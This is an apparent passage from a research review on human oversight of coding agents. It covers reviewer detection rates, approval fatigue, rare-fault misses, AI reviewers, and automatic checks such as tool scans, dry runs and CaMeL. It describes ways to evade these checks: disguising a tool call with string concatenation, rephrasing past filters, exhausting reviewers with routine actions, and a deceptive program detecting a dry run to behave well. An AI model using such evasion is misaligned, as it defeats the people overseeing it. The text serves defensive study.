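When people read, their eyes rest on one spot and then jump to another. Researchers call a rest longer than about 200 milliseconds a fixation, and a jump a saccade. The total length of the fixations on a passage shows how long someone spent reading it. The length of the saccades gives some idea of how they read, since short ones usually mean close, line-by-line reading and long ones mean skimming.

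Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used both measures to study how people read code they believe a model wrote. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but labels on some passages gave the name of an invented AI tool, a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the passage. Each passage had a label for only some participants, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from that of the code.

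The label added about 5 seconds to the time people spent looking at a six-line passage, which normally took 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time for a more complex 25-line passage. It made little difference for very short passages. Participants' saccades, the quick jumps the eyes make between points, stayed about the same length, so they don't seem to have read the labelled code more closely. In interviews, though, many said they had reviewed it more thoroughly.

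The extra time may still have helped participants find faults. Someone who reads a passage twice at the same pace spends longer on it without changing the length of their saccades, and might notice a fault the second time. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many the participants found, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the label helped anyone catch a problem.

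Participants may have spent some of the time using the prompt. Fourteen said they had used it in their review, seven as an explanation of the code, five as a requirement that the code had to meet, and two as both. Those who treated it as a requirement went back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that the model had done what it was asked to do. A reviewer of the invoice program has to make the same comparison with the user's instruction.

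### Labels and complexity

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) measured whether people made correct decisions when reviewing code. They had 385 participants each accept or reject a proposed revision to either simple or complex code. A label attributed the revision to either a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions, but participants were more likely to accept an incorrect revision when the code was complex.

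Putting an agent's whole plan in one readable program may make oversight harder. The program will often be more complex than the short pieces agents tend to write, and reviewers may then be more likely to approve it when something is wrong. A shorter program is easier to judge but shows less of the plan. Singh and colleagues tested revisions to existing software, so the size of this effect on approvals of an agent's actions is unknown.

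Other research on labels has given mixed results. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 engineers at Microsoft rate four pieces of code, each with a short note beside it giving the author's rank and stating whether the author had used AI. The mention of AI had no detectable effect on their ratings of the code or the author, though some of them may not have noticed it. They rated the same code higher when they thought a senior engineer had written it.

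Almost all of these engineers used AI to write their own code. Butler and colleagues describe an earlier study at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Reviewers who had adopted AI themselves showed almost no such bias, so the bias may fade as people get used to the tools.

Tang and colleagues found that people fixed more bugs when told that Copilot had written the code. The 14 participants who were told fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the 14 who weren't, though they also reported a heavier workload. Eleven of the uninformed participants never realised that a model had written the code. The study was small, and the difference only just reached statistical significance. Its participants were also repairing code, which takes longer and demands more attention than accepting or rejecting a revision.

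A reviewer at an approval screen already knows that the code comes from an agent, so a reminder would probably help less than an instruction about what to look for. Such an instruction helped reviewers in the experiment by Braz and colleagues.

### Faults that pass the checks

Early experiments with coding assistants suggested that people trusted them too much. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises one by Perry and colleagues, first published in 2022, in which 47 people did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. In 2023, Oh, Lee and colleagues tested poisoned assistants, which an attacker has tampered with so that they suggest insecure code. Professional developers who used a poisoned chat assistant were more likely to include insecure code than those who used a code-completion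 tool or no tool. Participants in both experiments were writing programs with help, which is a different job from approving a finished one.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people in a position closer to that of someone overseeing an agent. Each of the 36 participants, who had at least basic Python skills, used a coding agent to write six short functions. Two were correct, and two had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail. The other two had a silent defect, a fault that raises no error and passes the available checks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

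One task was to add up members' charges. In simplified form, the agent's code did this:

```
if charge["status"] == "approved":
    total += charge["amount"]
elif charge["status"] in ("refunded", "cancelled"):
    continue
```

The code skips refunds, although it should subtract them. A test with one approved charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error.

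Of the 71 tasks with a silent defect and usable results, participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%). The table shows how far they got in each half of the session. After the first half, participants saw how their solutions had done.

| | First half (36 tasks) | Second half (35 tasks) | Both (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
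| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it after all these steps | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Fixed it by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Participants checked the wrong thing more often than they skipped checking altogether, which was rare. In 23 tasks they made generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own work. In another five they examined a plausible risk that was unrelated to the fault. In five more they produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it.

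Participants fixed 51% of the faults in the second half, up from 28% in the first. They checked about as often as before, but they chose better checks and were better at interpreting the results. Seeing their earlier mistakes may have taught them what to look for, but the experiment can't separate this from practice because everyone saw how they had done.

### Confident mistakes

Participants usually did not realize when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the fault, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded, and it hardly changed after they saw their results from the first half. An approval screen that asked reviewers to rate their confidence would therefore do little to identify bad approvals.

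Time was a better guide to whether participants caught the fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the difference must be time spent on repairs. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught the fault (62%) than when they missed it (43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A harness that counted clicks and messages as signs of careful review could easily misclassify busy reviewers as attentive.

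Eye movements were less informative. Across all the tasks, participants made fewer fixations per minute when they caught the fault. But the 16 people who caught one fault and missed another made more fixations per minute when they caught it. Reviewers can apparently move their eyes in much the same way and get very different results, which is another reason not to read too much into the unchanged saccades in Khojah and colleagues' experiment.

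Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found the same overconfidence in a task that required no repairs. They gave 86 Python programmers short functions with model-written assertions about the results, and asked whether each assertion was correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true at a certain point and stops the program if it isn't. Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

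One function returned the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. Of the people who saw its correct assertion, 92% judged it correctly, compared with only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one. The incorrect assertion looked reasonable but failed when an item appeared twice in the first list, and readers had to think of that case to see the problem. On average, participants took 123 seconds when they identified an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one by mistake. Since they did not have to fix anything, the difference supports the idea that catching a fault itself takes longer.

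More skilled Python programmers did better in only one of the two studies. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants to rate their own Python skills, and the success rate on silent defects was 16.7% for the six beginners, 39.1% for the 23 intermediate programmers and 57.1% for the seven advanced ones. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experience or skill in Python affected accuracy. The tasks may explain the difference, because judging a single assertion requires less general programming skill than testing and repairing a function. People with more experience of AI tools did not do better in either study.

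### After a visible failure

A visible failure might make people check more carefully for a while. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that the failure made people more alert and that a single success undid this.

They call the result suggestive, partly because only six people had a correct task in between. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, although the result held after an adjustment for this. Another reason for doubt is that participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before that half's visible failure. If alertness had simply worn off, their success rate should have returned to roughly that level instead of falling to 9%. Chance probably explains some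 of the gap.

### From functions to actions

Unlike someone who approves an agent's program before it runs, participants in this study could try the function on any input, and a wrong result did no harm. A reviewer can't test the line that sends the invoice report without sending it, unless the harness provides a test run with dummy tools. When participants caught a fault, it was usually through targeted checks like these or specific questions to the agent. Only one or two of the 28 successes came from inspecting the code directly outside this process, according to the paper.

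A harmful action might be easier to see than these silent defects. In one of them, which only 1 of 12 people fixed, the code used `<=` instead of `<` and so merged back-to-back classes. An agent's program that deletes a folder or emails a stranger will often contain a line that openly does so. But the invoice program, too, differs from a correct version by a single word, and a reviewer who confirmed that the dates, the file name and the auditor's address were right could easily approve it.

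### What reviewers say they do

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about how they review pull requests written by people and by AI. Most were experienced developers, and 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. The table shows the percentage who chose each answer.

| | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 52.7 | 15.5 |
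| Usually approve once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5 | 55.2 |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0 | 23.8 |
| Block the change if they can't verify part of it in time | 19.4 | 43.9 |
| Run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1 | 65.0 |
| Rewrite some of the difficult logic to verify it | 11.1 | 20.5 |

These answers describe reviewers who would be hard to fool, which is difficult to reconcile with Singh and colleagues' experiment, where the label made no clear difference to what people accepted. The surveys may exaggerate the contrast because they asked people to compare the two kinds of code directly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written revisions without further explanation, even when these had passed automatic tests. It also notes that the question about AI always came second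 and asked specifically about an explanation from a human, so the differences are upper limits on the effect of authorship.

Reviewers could also be describing their habits accurately and still miss most faults. Only 15% of Rahman and colleagues' respondents said they would trust an AI's output on difficult logic if the tests passed. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants behaved similarly, relying on the required checks alone in only six of 71 tasks. They did the extra work that reviewers say they do, but often checked the wrong thing. Blocking a change when in doubt helps only if the reviewer has doubts, and most of the people who missed a silent defect had few doubts.

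Twenty of the 32 participants in Khojah and colleagues' study said they had reviewed labelled and unlabelled code in the same way, but they still tended to give the labelled passages or their prompts some extra attention. The other 12 changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logic. A reviewer who assumes an agent's logic is sound and checks only whether its code is tidy would probably approve the invoice program.

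Rahman and colleagues asked what made AI-written changes harder to approve. Of the 158 people who gave reasons, about 40% said the AI lacked knowledge of the wider project, which was the most common answer. This should be less of a problem for people who approve their own agent's program, since they set the task. But respondents also relied heavily on the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, and users who review their own agent wrote the prompt themselves, so they have nobody else's judgement to rely on.

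### Reviewers who can't program

All the participants in these experiments could read at least a little code. The six beginners in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, who could read and write only simple scripts, come closest to users who can't read code. They fixed about two of their 12 silent defects. Six people are too few for a reliable percentage, but people with no programming skills are unlikely to do better. People with less experience weren't correspondingly less confident, so a reviewer's confidence doesn't show that they understood the program.

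A reviewer who can't program may still recognise some of the words in a program. In the invoice example, they could probably guess that `write_file("report.csv", invoices)` puts the invoices in a file. But the agent chooses the names of its variables, and a small change removes the clue:

```
summary = invoices
write_file("report.csv", summary)
```

A programmer can see that `summary` is another name for the full table. Someone who reads only the familiar words would be reassured by the program, because they had asked for a summary.

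A developer could have a model describe each program in plain language. A good description might work better than the code. A user who wanted to send only totals would notice the problem if the description said "saves every invoice row in a file and sends it to the auditor," even if they couldn't program. But "prepares the March report and sends it to the auditor" is also true, and it doesn't tell the user that the file contains every invoice row.

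Kaufman and colleagues' experiment suggests that omissions like this are dangerous. Participants judged assertions that had either no comment or a plain English comment that was accurate, was wrong, described a stricter condition than the assertion did, or left out one of the assertion's conditions. Even accurate comments didn't make participants better at judging the assertions. They judged 54.3% correctly with incomplete comments and 62.7% with none, though this difference may be due to chance. They did significantly worse with incomplete comments than with accurate ones. They were also more confident with incomplete comments (4.25 out of 5) than with none (3.99).

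These programmers could compare the comment with the code. A person who can't read code has only the comment, so an accurate one might help them much more and a misleading one might do more harm. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025), an experiment with 173 programmers, found that the presence of AI-written comments affected how much of a suggested solution they used, regardless of their expertise.

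The reliability of a description depends largely on who writes it. If the agent describes its own program, it will probably repeat any misunderstanding of the task, and if it has a harmful aim, it can leave out whatever would reveal it. A separate model that sees both the program and the user's instruction could do better, but it may also make mistakes, and the user couldn't check its description against the code.

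Even a complete and accurate description won't stop every harmful action, since participants in Yan's experiment often approved overreaching actions that the prompts described in plain language.

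## How much reviewing people can keep up

Participants in code review experiments had agreed to read the code they were given. In ordinary work, reviewers may skim a program or never open it, and agents can write programs faster than anyone can read them. The largest records of what reviewers do come from GitHub, where developers store and review software and agents now submit their own pull requests (proposed code changes).

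### Pull requests with no recorded review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. They found no recorded review for 61.38% of them, and another 7,625 had reviews only from other AI tools. People visibly took part in the remaining 5,350, or about 16% of the total. Of all the comments people left, 28% were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a formatting error, rather than evaluations.

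Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In the average project they sampled, 34.5% of merged pull requests written by agents had no human review, compared with 30.5% of those written by people. These percentages include pull requests reviewed only by an AI tool, so the comparable figure from Duma and colleagues is 84%.

Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Agarwal and colleagues looked only at merged pull requests, while Duma and colleagues also included rejected and unresolved ones. Every project in Agarwal and colleagues' sample had pull requests from both agents and people. When Duma and colleagues limited their data to such projects, the share without visible human involvement fell from 84% to 70%.

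They also averaged differently, with Duma and colleagues pooling all the pull requests and Agarwal and colleagues averaging the projects' rates. Suppose one project merges 900 agent-written pull requests, 90% of them unreviewed, and another merges 100, 10% of them unreviewed. Pooling gives 82% unreviewed, while averaging the two projects' rates gives 50%.

Review habits were also changing. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, pooled by month, the share of merged agent-written pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026. The share for human-written ones held steady at about 14%. Duma and colleagues' data come mostly from the earlier period.

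A maintainer (someone who runs a project) can read a change and merge it without comment, and Duma and colleagues couldn't distinguish this from merging it unread. In projects with both kinds of pull request, people left visible traces on 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones, so the low figure may largely reflect how open-source projects work. Even a recorded review may just say "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), which doesn't prove that the reviewer read the change carefully.

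Agarwal and colleagues also found that in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person involved was the one who had set the agent to work. By comparison, only the author took part in 21.5% of human-written pull requests. Review by only the person who started the agent is closest to an approval screen, where the user who set the task usually decides alone.

### How much harm reviewers would catch

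Suppose agents write *N* programs a day and a share *h* of them is harmful. Reviewers actually read a share *r* of the programs, and they recognise the harm in a share *d* of the harmful ones they read. The number of harmful programs they catch each day is:

```
N × h × r × d
```

If agents write 200 programs a day, 1% of them harmful, and reviewers read half (*r* = 0.5), the number caught depends on *d*. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, 46% of instructed programmers spotted the password in the log. With *d* = 0.46, reviewers would catch 200 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.46 harmful programs a day. Over two days, they would catch about one and let through about three. The table shows how many of the two harmful programs a day they would catch with other values of *r* and *d*.

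| Share read | Detection rate 20% | Detection rate 46% | Detection rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.60 |

At a detection rate of 46%, reviewers who read every program would still miss more than half of the harmful ones. The Solana developers reviewed about six lines a minute. At that pace, reading 200 ten-line programs a day would take five and a half hours. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites estimates that developers spend 6.4 hours a week on review in open-source projects, by their own account, and 3.2 hours at Google. A reviewer with 3.2 hours a week could read about 23 of the 200 programs each day. She would catch one harmful program every nine or ten working days, out of about 19 that arrived in that time.

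The amount of code to review is also growing. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and lines of code per change by 106%, which together imply about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same period. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a mid-sized company that ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The review load doubled as well, and AI review largely replaced human review.

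The formula assumes that reviewers are as likely to read a harmful program as a harmless one. They could catch more harmful programs by reading the ones that look riskiest, and developers do seem to be selective about what they review. Among projects that merge some changes without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Being selective helps only if harmful programs look riskier than others, and an agent or attacker hiding something would try to make them look routine.

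### One program or several prompts

Code might reduce the number of requests people have to review by combining several into one. The invoice program replaced five tool calls, so 200 programs like it would replace 1,000 calls. If each harmful program contains one harmful call, two harmful programs among the 200 would correspond to two harmful calls among the 1,000. With separate calls, *N* is five times as large and *h* is a fifth as large, so the amount of harm to find is the same. Code therefore helps only if people read a larger share of programs than of tool-call prompts, or recognise harm in programs more often.

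Reading a program doesn't necessarily take less time than approving its calls one by one. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took about 16 seconds over a plain prompt, so five prompts would take 80 seconds, while reading ten lines of code at the Solana developers' pace would take 100. Harnesses also tend to show prompts for only some calls. In the invoice case, the user saw one prompt, for the call that sent the file, and reading the whole program would have taken about six times as long. Reading code saves a lot of time when the program contains a loop. Approving 40 files one by one would take almost 11 minutes, while reading the two-line loop that sends them would take about 20 seconds.

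### Fatigue and habit

Most of Claude Code's permission prompts are routine, so the 3% refusal rate is weak evidence of how carefully people read them. To test how people respond to dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

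The testers were in a test environment, so they may have cared less than they would have about their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If the command didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts before seeing it may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, 5% is very low for commands meant to be obvious.

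The 13.6% combines *r* and *d*, since some testers probably didn't read the command at all. At this rate, people in the example above would stop 0.27 harmful calls a day. Reviewers who read half of the programs would stop more if they recognised over 27% of the harmful ones they read. The programmers who found the password in the log would easily exceed 27%, but they reviewed one piece of code rather than 200 a day.

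Many people turn off the approval prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules covered any Python program. If an agent acts by writing Python, such a rule approves all its actions in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts off. Of the 290 reports of damage and other trouble with files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved automatic approval. Some users had chosen it to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

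Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people review more closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who weren't, perhaps because they used agents more. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that people may keep approving an action because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, rather than because they trust the agent more. A harness that learned what to allow from past approvals could therefore allow actions that people had approved only because they were tired.

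Something similar may happen with code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, in 11,429 reviews altogether. In the earliest tenth of each person's reviews, reviewers approved 27.9% of the pull requests and left an average of 1.01 comments on particular lines of code. In the latest tenth, they approved 42.4% and left 0.79 comments. The pull requests hadn't become smaller, and approval of human-written ones in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient with everyone.

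Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which people look less carefully at something the more often they have seen it turn out fine. But they didn't measure the quality of the agents' code. If it improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more of it and would have found less to comment on. Comments are also a crude measure of attention. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up on the same data, reports that half of the comments have 11 words or fewer.

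Agarwal and colleagues point out that they found the opposite trend, with a growing share of agent-written pull requests getting some human review. The two findings are compatible, because projects may have reviewed more of what agents submitted while each reviewer looked less closely. In that case, *r* would have risen as *d* fell.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to explore what fatigue could do to safety. The reviewer in it is an assumption, not a measurement of real people. He makes no mistakes on his first *C* reviews. After that his reliability drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%:

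```
reliability at review n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))
```

If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or blocking. An automatic guard scored each action's risk and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. When the guard sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the 64% it scored as riskiest, 42% got through, even though some dangerous actions never reached the reviewer.

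More review makes things worse here because most of the extra actions are safe, and they use up the reviewer's attention before he gets to dangerous ones. If the guard had chosen actions at random, more review would still have helped, but less and less. If a fresh reviewer's detection rate is 46% and declines along Turan's curve, with *C* at 25, someone who read 100 of the 200 programs would catch about 0.26 harmful ones a day. Someone who read all 200 would catch about 0.35, only about a third more.

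An attacker could deliberately tire a reviewer by burying one malicious action among routine ones. In the simulation, when a guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. When a guard sent only 26%, the success rate stayed at zero until there were about 100. Fewer prompts of any kind should therefore make this attack harder, which favours programs. But an attacker might also get an agent to pad a program with harmless lines.

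Turan states that his main result follows from the shape of the curve he chose. Anthropic's testers got worse as their sessions went on, but they started at about 17%, far from perfect.

### Why people miss rare things

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear, which is another reason, besides fatigue, to expect low detection rates in real use. In the standard experiment, participants look at a series of cluttered images and report whether each contains a target. Psychologists had usually put a target in half or all of the images. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner made targets rare and found that people missed a much larger share of them. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in at most one image in ten.

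Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had specialists read the same breast scans in two settings. HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that they missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare. They missed 12% when the scans were part of a set with many cancers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the normal rate in North American screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women, which is lower than the rate of harmful programs in the example.

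People miss rare targets partly because "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, so they come to expect it and give it sooner. Some misses are slips, which people correct if they can change their last answer. Attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering.

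False alarms probably strengthen the expectation that nothing is wrong. With plain prompts, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused about 8% of legitimate requests. If reviewers of the 200 programs refused the same share of the 99 harmless ones they read each day, they would wrongly refuse about eight a day, or roughly 18 for every harmful program they caught. People whose suspicions are wrong that often may well stop acting on them.

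Many of the studies of reviewers may therefore overstate how well people would do in practice, because problems were common in them. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment broke a rule, as did seven of the 18 actions in Yan's, and everyone in Braz and colleagues' experiment reviewed code with two vulnerabilities. The specialists who read breast scans found about a fifth fewer cancers when cancer was rare. If the same were true of code, the 46% detection rate would fall to about 37%. This is only a guess, because following data through a program differs from searching an image.

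Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session and refused it 13.6% of the time, while Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of rule-breaking requests on the plain prompt. The testers may have refused less often partly because dangerous commands were rare, but the volunteers also knew that their task was to judge requests.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of trials with many targets and telling people whether they had been right. A harness could do something similar by slipping in dummy harmful programs and telling reviewers when they missed one. But the bursts also increased false alarms, and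 the dummies would give people more to read. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect stubborn and notes that it also affects airport security staff and drivers watching for hazards.

### Whether AI reviewers relieve the load

If people can't read everything, an AI reviewer could read it first. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied 3,109 agent-written pull requests with review comments. Their main comparison covers those that had received no formal decision. Projects merged 68.37% of those that only people had reviewed and 45.20% of those that only AI tools had reviewed.

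Merge rates are weak evidence for Chowdhury and colleagues' conclusion that AI tools can't replace human reviewers. A tool that found more real problems would also lead to fewer merges, and people may choose to comment on changes they already want, leaving the others to the tools. The paper's evidence on the comments is more useful. In 60.2% of the 98 pull requests that projects closed without merging after an AI-only review, fewer than a third of the comments raised an important problem, such as a crash, a security flaw or poor performance. The researchers identified these comments partly by keyword, so they may have missed some. A person relying on these tools would still have had to pick out the comments that mattered.

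Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how an AI review affects the person who reads it. Twenty-nine developers did 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems, mostly code quality issues but also some logic errors. They did some reviews alone and started others from either a ChatGPT review or a review that listed every planted problem, which they believed an AI had written.

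| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and people who started from them found few others. They concentrated on the lines the review had mentioned. Nor did either kind of AI review save time, since people had to read the comments and check them against the code. (The differences in time and confidence may be due to chance.)

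The model was GPT-4, and current models would find far more. The complete review gives some idea of the effect, since people kept nearly everything in it and the final result was as good as the review they started from. With an AI reviewer, *d* may depend mostly on what the AI finds. That is fine if the AI is reliable, but it gives weak protection against harm that the AI misses or that an attacker designed to get past it. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's review only after they have done their own, which would keep their judgement independent but wouldn't save them any reading.

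AI review can also give maintainers more work. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared 689 maintainers who began using GitHub's AI reviewer in 2025 with others who hadn't yet done so. After adopting it, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Human-written pull requests that the tool had reviewed were merged slightly faster, while those from automated accounts took longer. Maintainers chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have adopted it because they expected more work, so the tool may not have caused all of the increase.

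Reviewers' workload falls most clearly when software decides which changes they don't need to read. Meta's system combines a risk score, an AI reviewer and fixed rules, and it had approved and merged more than 331,000 changes by the time Adams and colleagues wrote. Developers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. The system picks the safest changes, though, so these rates don't show that it reviews as well as a person would.

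Reviewers can also use a risk score to choose which programs to read. Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that would cause an incident. If a score worked that well on the 200 programs, reviewers would read only 20 a day, and these would include, on average, 1.2 of the two harmful ones. If reviewers detected 46% of the harmful programs they read, they would catch 0.55 a day, more than they would by reading 100 programs chosen at random. But Meta's score predicts accidents from past incidents, and a program that deliberately sends the wrong table to an approved auditor might be scored as low risk.

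## Automatic checks that code makes possible

Software can check every program an agent writes and send only some of them to a person. The simplest checks search for the names of risky tools, while the strictest can rule out certain data leaks before a program starts. Few of these checks depend on a person being able to read the program, so this benefit of acting through code is different from the one claimed for readable code.

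### Scanning for sensitive tools

CUGA is an open-source agent from IBM that writes code to do office work, such as looking up a customer's insurance cover. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company can give CUGA a list of tools that need approval. After CUGA writes a program, it scans the code for calls to those tools. If it finds one, it pauses until a person confirms, unless the company has switched on automatic approval.

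In a demonstration, a user asks CUGA to delete every contact in a customer database, and a filter on incoming requests blocks this. The researchers then suppose that an attacker gets past the filter by rephrasing the request. The agent writes code to delete a database, and the scan holds the program for confirmation.

The scan decides when to ask a person but not whether the action is right. If `send_file` were on the list, the invoice program would cause a pause, and so would a correct program that sent only the totals. A simple search for tool names can also miss calls:

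```
action = getattr(tools, "send" + "_file")
action("report.csv", to="auditor")
```

These lines call `send_file` without containing its name. A harness that stops each call as it happens, as Cloudflare's does, would catch it. Unlike such a harness, scanning can stop a program before any of its earlier steps have run.

CUGA's full set of policies raised task success by 15 to 38 percentage points on two small benchmarks of office work. Shlomov and colleagues attribute the gains on one benchmark to other parts of the system, such as step-by-step instructions and warnings about unreliable tools. They don't report how often the approval step stopped something harmful, or whether people made the right decision when asked for approval.

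### Dry runs

A dry run can reveal things that a scan can't, such as how many rows a table has or which address a program will look up. The harness runs the program on a copy of the data, replaces any tool that affects the outside world with a dummy, and records what the program tried to do. For the invoice program, the record might show that the auditor would receive 412 rows with suppliers' bank details. A user who wanted only totals would be more likely to notice that than one wrong word on line 9. A dry run would also expose the version split into two programs, if the copy included the file that the reconciling program had saved.

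Dry runs would have helped with the harmless-looking commands in Wu, Chen and colleagues' experiment. Running each command on a copy of the files would have shown which ones it deleted, even when the harmful code was in a compiled binary.

Dummy tools have to return something, though. If a program gets a price from a supplier's website and acts on it, the dummy must make up a price, and the real price may send the program down a different branch. Researchers already test agents with imitation tools. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) cites ToolEmu, which uses them to expose serious failures. Finding an agent's general weaknesses this way is easier than predicting what one program will do on a particular day. The data may also change between the dry run and the real one. A program written to deceive could check for signs of a dry run, such as a missing file, and behave well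 if it found them.

### Tracking where data came from

The strongest checks follow data through a program. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which does this to protect agents from instructions hidden in the material they read. CaMeL builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. A privileged model, which is given only the user's request, plans the task and can use tools. A quarantined model reads emails, files and web pages but has no tools.

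Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains what CaMeL adds, using a user who wants to send Bob a document he asked for at a meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The privileged model writes a program along these lines:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
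title = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
send_file(fetch(title), to=address)
```

Hidden instructions in the notes can't add a step to this program, because the privileged model wrote it without seeing the notes. The instructions can still make the quarantined model return an attacker's address, which was the weakness in Willison's original design. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so `address` is labeled as coming from the notes.

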